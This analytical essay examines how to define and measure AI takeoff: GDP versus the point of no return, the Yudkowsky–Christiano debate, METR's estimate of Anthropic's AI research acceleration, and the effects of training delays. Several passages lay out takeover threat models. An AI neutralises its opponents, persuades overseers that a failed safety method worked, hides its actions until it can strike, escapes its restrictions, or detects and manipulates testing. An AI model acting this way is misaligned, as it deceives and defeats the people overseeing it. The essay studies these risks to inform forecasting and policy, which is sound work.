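Suppose AI that can raise economic growth arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI that can end human control arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. People then lose control in 2033, three years before growth rises, even though the AI that raises growth arrived first. The two dates coincide only if both kinds of AI arrive together and take equally long to have their effects, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects this. By a rise in growth he means a noticeable one, such as to 9% a year or more. He accepts that people might lose control at about the same time as growth rises, or even years later, and says this only confirms how loosely the two are connected.

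He lists several ways in which humans could lose control first. Politics and war may be easier for an AI to master than the whole range of work in an economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace an accountant, but a political faction might consider that a low price for a strategist.

Takeovers can also be quicker than economic change. To raise world output, companies have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with hostile aims could win by neutralising its opponents, who in 2020 were mostly a small group of researchers, so it might not have to conquer anything at first. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI would only have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably already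 be telling them.

In other scenarios nobody seizes power. Rival superpowers might keep most of their best AI research off the market, so the economy never benefits from it. AI might also help more people build weapons that could end civilisation. Kokotajlo notes that dozens of actors can already cause a catastrophe on that scale, but none can accelerate world growth.

AI research could also advance faster than the economy adopts its results. By the time companies have deployed tools good enough to raise growth, laboratories may have built several better generations, including one that ends human control. A participant in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* expects something like this if takeoff comes within about four years. The participant thinks a company able to run ten million human-level AIs would use them as AI researchers rather than as workers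 across the economy.

### Whether useful AI would spread in time

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about these delays. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended. He argued that a vaccine would hardly arrive sooner if an AI designed it in an hour instead of a day, because bureaucracy takes up most of the time. Laws that stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. He also thought dangerous behaviour would have thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait until it could hide everything, and then strike. A small gain in ability could therefore have an enormous effect, with no smaller effect beforehand to warn anyone.

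Christiano replied that AI would become useful gradually. At some point it would make all of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He expected investment to be in the trillions of dollars by then. He has also told Kokotajlo that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies will be able to deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one exists.

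Christiano responded to Kokotajlo's scenarios with probabilities that he said he had made up on the spot. He gave about a 25% chance to a fast takeoff, by his own definition, and about 10% to AI gaining the skills to take over the world before the skills to accelerate the economy. He gave 5% to hoarding, because a country that hoarded its AI would need a very large lead over rivals that were growing rich by using theirs. He thought that if people could summon unprecedented political will, output would probably be doubling every year before it was too late for them to act.

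Both men have evidence, since regulators do hold up useful inventions and investors do fund promising ones. Rising growth is a timely warning only if companies adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. If AI takes two years to go from useful to dangerous and companies take five years to adopt it, people lose control before growth rises. If those numbers were reversed, people would see growth rise three years before AI became dangerous.

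### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He argues that in the year 1000 it was unclear which culture would come to dominate the world, but that by 1700 it was fairly clear and people outside the West could do little about it. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. At the 10 to 100 times faster pace that Christiano expects, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to 1.5 to 15 years.

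Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. He pointed to a British population growing at 0.14% a year, a rate that doubles a population in 500 years. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. So an observer with good figures might have seen the change coming. Kokotajlo answered with other estimates, in which several earlier centuries had grown faster, but he conceded that the precedent supported his case less than he had thought. He had already called the precedent far from perfect, partly because nothing in it obviously corresponds to an AI that its makers fail to align.

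Economic history offers better evidence for one part of the argument. In the discussion beneath the essay, Matthew Barnett cited work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Businesses must reorganise at great cost to use these technologies, which may at first reduce output. This is a reason to expect growth to come late, though it doesn't show that a loss of control would come early.

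### Slow takeoffs with sudden growth, and the reverse

Kokotajlo also thinks output is a poor measure of takeoff speed, and he describes two futures in which it would be misleading.

In one scenario, AI products earn huge profits but take years to spread across the world. By the time somebody builds an AI able to end human control, there have been plenty of smaller failures, many projects are competing, and everyone is alarmed. The AI neutralises its opponents quickly, while economic output is still growing at its usual rate. Research then accelerates, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between. Kokotajlo calls this a slow takeoff because people had years to prepare, but it is a fast one by Christiano's test.

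In the other, a government joins forces with a leading company and requisitions all the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and get human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at predicting human behaviour. It soon neutralises its opponents, and people lose control with hardly any warning. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, and it needs time to get more computing power and escape its restrictions. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

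Kokotajlo would judge speed by five conditions in what he calls the crucial period, which leads up to the first major point at which AI could end human control. The more fully they hold, the slower the takeoff:

1. **Warning shots.** Smaller failures of AI happen before a catastrophic one, and people can learn from them.
2. **Diversity of systems.** The AIs that matter differ from one another, instead of all being adapted copies of one model.
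3. **Awareness of risk.** Many more people are very worried about AI.
4. **Many competing projects.** Progress is spread widely, with no small group of projects far ahead.
5. **General upheaval.** Important things are happening fast, and new technology has changed the strategic situation from what people expected.

A reader suggested adding foreseeability as a condition. It holds if nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability while most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered merging it with the conditions about warnings and awareness.

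These conditions are a much better guide than a growth rate to how well prepared people would be. But they don't measure a length of time, and one can hold without the others. A takeoff with many competing projects and no warning shots is slow in one respect and fast in another, and Kokotajlo gives no rule for weighing the two. A single condition can also both help and hurt, since having many projects makes it harder for one of them to dominate but also harder for all of them to agree to stop.

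### Is output good enough?

In a version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* with added replies, Kokotajlo answers the objection that any proxy for the point of no return will be imperfect, and that economic output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He would rather work hard to sharpen a vague definition of what matters than have a precise definition of something else. He also expects people to find better proxies, and agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects is one.

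This is a good answer for someone planning a career, who can live with a vague date. It is less satisfactory for a parliament, because a law needs a trigger that everyone can recognise, such as growth passing 9% a year. A law could not be set to take effect when people have lost most of their influence over AI, and it would be too late to pass one after that had happened.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize control, so it should raise economic growth at least somewhat before it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that AI must automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, to raise growth noticeably. By then it may also be able to do all the tasks needed for at least one way of ending human control.

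The size of the world economy strengthens his reply. If output is about $100 trillion a year, lifting growth from 3% to 9% means adding an extra $6 trillion in a single year. An AI industry that added an extra $1 trillion would be extremely useful, but it would raise growth by only one percentage point, which a rise in oil prices could hide. Useful applications will probably come before a loss of control, but they are likely to show up first in companies' accounts.

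### One history, several takeoffs

The choice of endpoint can change the date at which a takeoff ends by years, as in this invented history. By mid-2029, armies and companies in several countries rely on AI systems that nobody fully understands, and the last workable proposal to slow down fails. This is the point of no return. Human-level AI arrives six months later, but it is expensive and chips are scarce. A year after that, a laboratory has superintelligence. By July 2031, a system nominally under one government's control could overpower everyone else. At the start of 2033, AI becomes cheap and plentiful enough to do all cognitive work, and growth follows as companies build factories and robots.

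| Event | Date | Length of takeoff, counted from human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | 1 July 2029 | −6 months |
| Human-level AI | 1 January 2030 | (start) |
| Superintelligence | 1 January 2031 | 1 year |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 1 July 2031 | 18 months |
| Full automation of cognitive labour | 1 January 2033 | 3 years |
| End of the first year in which output doubles | 31 December 2037 | 8 years |

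The takeoff lasts one year or eight, depending on the endpoint. Bostrom would call both lengths moderate, so his categories don't distinguish them. If AI reached Davidson's earlier starting point, 20% automation, on 1 January 2029, the takeoff as he defines it would last four years.

A negative length means the endpoint came before the start, so anyone who had planned to deal with the problem once human-level AI arrived would have been six months late. Forecasters already allow for negative intervals with economic endpoints. The Metaculus question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) collects forecasts of the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any previous year. The median forecast is about four years, but forecasters put a one-in-four chance on the jump in output coming at least 1.9 years *before* AGI.

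Suppose that output in the invented history grows by 3% a year until the end of 2032, then by 5%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% in the next five years. Output grows 2.2-fold from 2033 to 2036, so it doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, 2037, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Growth first passes 9% in 2034. A government that waited for growth to pass 9% would see the full-year figures in early 2035, about five and a half years after the point of no return.

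Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that when forecasts are only a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. For the automation of AI research, she distinguishes three milestones. AI reaches adequacy when it could make any progress at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people would. At supremacy, people only get in the way, as they do in chess today. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. "AI will automate AI research" could therefore refer to a date two years away or five, depending on the definition.

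The table below matches each endpoint in the invented history to a decision that depends on it, and gives the time a planner would have left on 1 January 2027.

| Decision | Endpoint to use | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Which research or political campaign could still reduce the risk | Point of no return | 2.5 years |
| How to check the work of AI that is far better than its supervisors | Superintelligence | 4 years |
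| How to protect a country from domination by a rival | Decisive strategic advantage | 4.5 years |
| How to replace taxes and benefits that depend on wages | Full automation of cognitive labour | 6 years |
| How much to borrow against future growth | One-year doubling of output | 11 years |

A researcher who used the last date could begin a seven-year project and finish it four and a half years too late. A finance ministry whose plans ended in July 2029 would make the opposite mistake, ignoring years in which people still had to pay rent even though they could no longer decide what became of AI.

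## What these endpoints make hard to measure

A researcher or ministry that has chosen an endpoint needs to know how near it is. They can repeat a test to check a score, but they can't rerun history with one more treaty to find out whether the point of no return has passed, or stage a world takeover to find out whether someone has a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why nobody can observe them directly

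The only complete test of a decisive strategic advantage is an attempt to dominate the world. If a government never uses its AI to try to disarm every other country, analysts can't tell from its record whether the attempt would have succeeded. They can test parts of the capacity, such as breaking into a simulated command network, but they then have to guess how the parts would work together against an enemy who fights back. Anthropic also warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

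The point of no return depends on leverage, the most that any available action could still add to the probability of a good outcome. Measuring leverage means comparing the futures with and without an action, only one of which happens. Suppose a parliament votes down a pause on AI in 2027 and people lose control in 2029. Whether the vote was the last chance depends on whether the pause would have held, other countries would have joined and researchers would have used the time well. Two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about this. If one puts each of these conditions at 90% and the other puts each at 50%, their estimates of the chance that the pause would have worked are 73% and 12.5%.

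An actor's advantage also depends on what its rivals are hiding. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, and said it did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On the company's benchmark index, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead. But it made a big jump on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A rival that knew only the index score would have badly underestimated how much Model 2 could help to build its successor. A military laboratory would have no reason to disclose that such a system existed.

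Forecasts can also change the date they predict. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that work down. Suppose a forecaster predicts that people will lose control in 2028, governments believe it and slow AI down, and people don't lose control until 2033. The forecast will look five years too early, although it may have been right when the forecaster made it. If rivals instead react by racing or sabotaging each other, the same forecast could bring the date forward.

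A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days can check whether it rained on about 70 of them. Forecasts of people permanently losing control of AI can't be checked this way, because it can happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of it happening by 2030 and another gives 60%. If it happens, people may not survive to compare the forecasts. If it hasn't happened by then, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 40%, which is weak evidence that the first has better judgement.

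Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions that come up more often. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and by November the leading estimate was about two times. Such results help in judging a forecaster, but someone who is good at predicting rates of progress may still be poor at predicting how governments will respond.

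Observers may disagree about when the point of no return occurred, even in hindsight. Kokotajlo puts it no later than 1700 for the European conquests, but thinks the outcome was still much easier to change in 1500, which leaves a window of about two centuries. A forecasting site could never have resolved a question asking for the year, and a similar question about AI would have the same problem.

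### Has AI sped up AI research?

The effect of AI on AI research should be much easier to measure than any of the three endpoints. It is already happening and producing data, and in 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, let outsiders examine that data. Anthropic had also written down in advance what would count as a dramatic effect.

Under its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, the company observes or expects a doubling of the normal rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. "Normal" means both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second case also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial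 part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified this because readers pointed out that an earlier version could also have meant doubling its researchers' productivity.

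The two meanings differ greatly. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the rate of progress varies with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate then takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a very uncertain estimate of ten times as much labour.

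So an AI that doubled researchers' productivity would fall far short of the threshold.

METR, the independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 trying to measure the acceleration. About two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try out the unreleased models. The main measure they could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Because Anthropic never released some of the models, METR also used the date when most employees had access to each one, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

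| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic staff, on their own productivity | About 12 times |

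The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR says the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look bigger, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Adding recent internal models raised the main estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz, so an outsider with only the public models would have found less acceleration.

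The last row comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and question framing. Still, the figure of 12 is close to Cotra's ten, so it is at least compatible with a doubling.

METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made an unusually large jump, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify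 to human research. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI by itself would have made progress only about 1.8 times as fast. That can still meet the threshold, because Anthropic requires AI to be a substantial cause, not necessarily the only one.

Readers can't check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and it makes the problem worse, because the best evidence about acceleration will often be what a company most wants to hide. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so the public has an expert judgement but little of the evidence behind it.

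There is also no agreed date on which Anthropic crossed the threshold. In August it reported a speed-up of less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points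 out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

Anthropic had a good reason to let itself act on expected acceleration: by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the reliability of a threshold that a company can meet by expectation depends on the accuracy of the company's forecasts, and Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

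15 July and 10 November are almost four months apart, which at double speed amounts to nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic could not narrow the date further, even with its own data and an outside review. A government trying to date a rival country's decisive advantage would not have that kind of data or review.

### What people could measure instead

Kokotajlo accepts the market value of the leading AI projects as a better proxy than economic output. Share prices are public and depend on what investors expect, so they could rise years before growth does. They would reflect a widespread belief that AI was about to become enormously profitable, but they are a much worse guide to who will control it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% when it announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors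 may have thought the delay too short to matter, or hoped that a similar law would hold back Anthropic's rivals. Shares are also worthless to their owners in any future where ownership no longer counts, so the price reveals little about how likely investors think that future is. Market value also can't be used to track a secret government laboratory, which has no shares.

Revenue has a different flaw, which is that companies' combined growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. If one company has 90%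 of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

In the discussion of whether a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills, and combinations of skills, that could bring about a point of no return if one faction or the AIs had enough of them relative to everyone else, and then looking for a way to measure each. Separate measures would reveal an AI that was outstanding at persuasion and mediocre at everything else, which an average score would hide, but they would miss any route that nobody had listed. Skill relative to everyone else would also be hard to measure, because a persuasion test given to an AI doesn't measure how well the public can resist. A long list would raise false alarms too. If ten independent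 tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 40%, and governments might soon ignore the alarms.

Another participant in that discussion proposed an upper bound of control of more than half of world output, which should be enough to win by brute force. Planners could start from there and adjust downwards for quicker routes. Tracking shares of output would reveal a slow economic conquest well before it was complete. A bloc that began with 30% of output and grew by 20% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would need more than five years to pass half. But the measure would miss a coup, a persuasion campaign or a successful attack on a rival's nuclear forces by a much smaller economy. Nuclear deterrence also means that half of world output isn't a firm upper bound. The participant also wanted a lower bound, perhaps based on the fact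 that no human has ever taken over the world by persuasion, but nobody has worked one out.

Sytsma prefers to measure feedback, or how strongly a lead reinforces itself, rather than wait for any single technological measure to cross a threshold. This approach could detect an advantage years before the leader looked dominant, which matters because a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small.

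The hard part is measuring the feedback early enough. Consider a leader that is about 11% ahead, counting only the part of the gap that grows or shrinks by itself. If the gap grows by 5% of its size each year, the leader is 13% ahead after three years. If it shrinks by 5% a year, the leader is 9% ahead. Noise in the data could easily hide a difference that small. After twenty years the figures are 29% and 4%, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the follower has missed its best chance to act. METR's work also shows how difficult it is to measure feedback even inside one company. AI could speed up every laboratory equally, so feedback within companies does not necessarily widen the gap between them. Sytsma's approach would also miss a group that seized the leading country's government.

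The most developed set of indicators is economic. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity", in which improvements in AI make growth rise ever faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of them, covers these with five indicators and adds seven others. For each indicator, the economists fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, hold it flat at its 2010 level and simulate how far the indicator would normally stray from there. A recent value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts against takeoff. These were the results in mid-2026:

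| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Computing and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; real interest rates; energy consumption; two measures of how much spending on goods ends up with owners of capital |
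| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Five of the twelve indicators reached the mild or strong range, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But both of the strong ones continue trends that began long before modern AI, and the method is designed to count a continuing trend as evidence. Growth and productivity, which would matter most in an economic takeoff, look normal.

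These indicators would detect automation that was changing the economy, and using twelve makes one odd figure less likely to mislead people. They would miss AI capabilities that companies had not yet put to use, because the lab chose to track direct economic effects rather than more speculative early signs.

### Six weeks' delay, or two days

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the decision will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

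Six weeks is 42 days, so about 94% of the delay disappears. Such a small effect makes sense only if most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues during the delay. Anthropic delayed one stage of building one model. Its researchers can still look for better algorithms with the models they have, and OpenAI and Google don't have to wait. The estimate therefore depends on how much of Anthropic's progress has to wait for the new model, how quickly it can catch up afterwards, and whether a rival would have reached the dangerous capabilities first.

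*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to study a related proposal by Amodei that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In the takeoff model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effects are small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

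A 14-day wait achieves more than a 42-day delay partly because the wait applies again to every new frontier model, while the training delay happens once. The two estimates also have different endpoints, superintelligence in one and dangerous capabilities in the other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models lead up to the critical stage. Six 14-day waits would then delay that stage by 84 days, more than the model estimates, but only if research stops completely during each wait.

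Converting days of delay into leverage still requires an estimate of how much the extra time improves the outcome. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires an international agreement. If a year's delay added ten percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, which is a generous assumption, and every day counted equally, two and a half days would add about 0.07 points.

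That sum leaves out how other people might respond to the delay, which amounts to assuming that they won't. Anthropic's decision could persuade a rival to slow down, or make it easier to pass a law. Nobody knows how likely such effects are, but even a 2% chance that the decision led to a year-long slowdown across the industry would add about seven days to the expected delay, almost three times the AI Futures Project's figure.

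Kokotajlo told people who wanted a precise measure that he would rather have a rough measure of what matters. The training delay illustrates this. The number of days is easier to model, but it could be nearly irrelevant if the decision mainly affects other companies and governments. However, a rough measure of what matters is easy to abuse. A company could defend almost any gesture by claiming a small chance that it would inspire everybody else, and no one could prove the claim wrong. The two-to-three-day estimate makes that defence harder because it rules out the idea that the delay gains much time by itself. Anyone who thinks the delay matters now has to say whose behaviour it will change and how likely that is.
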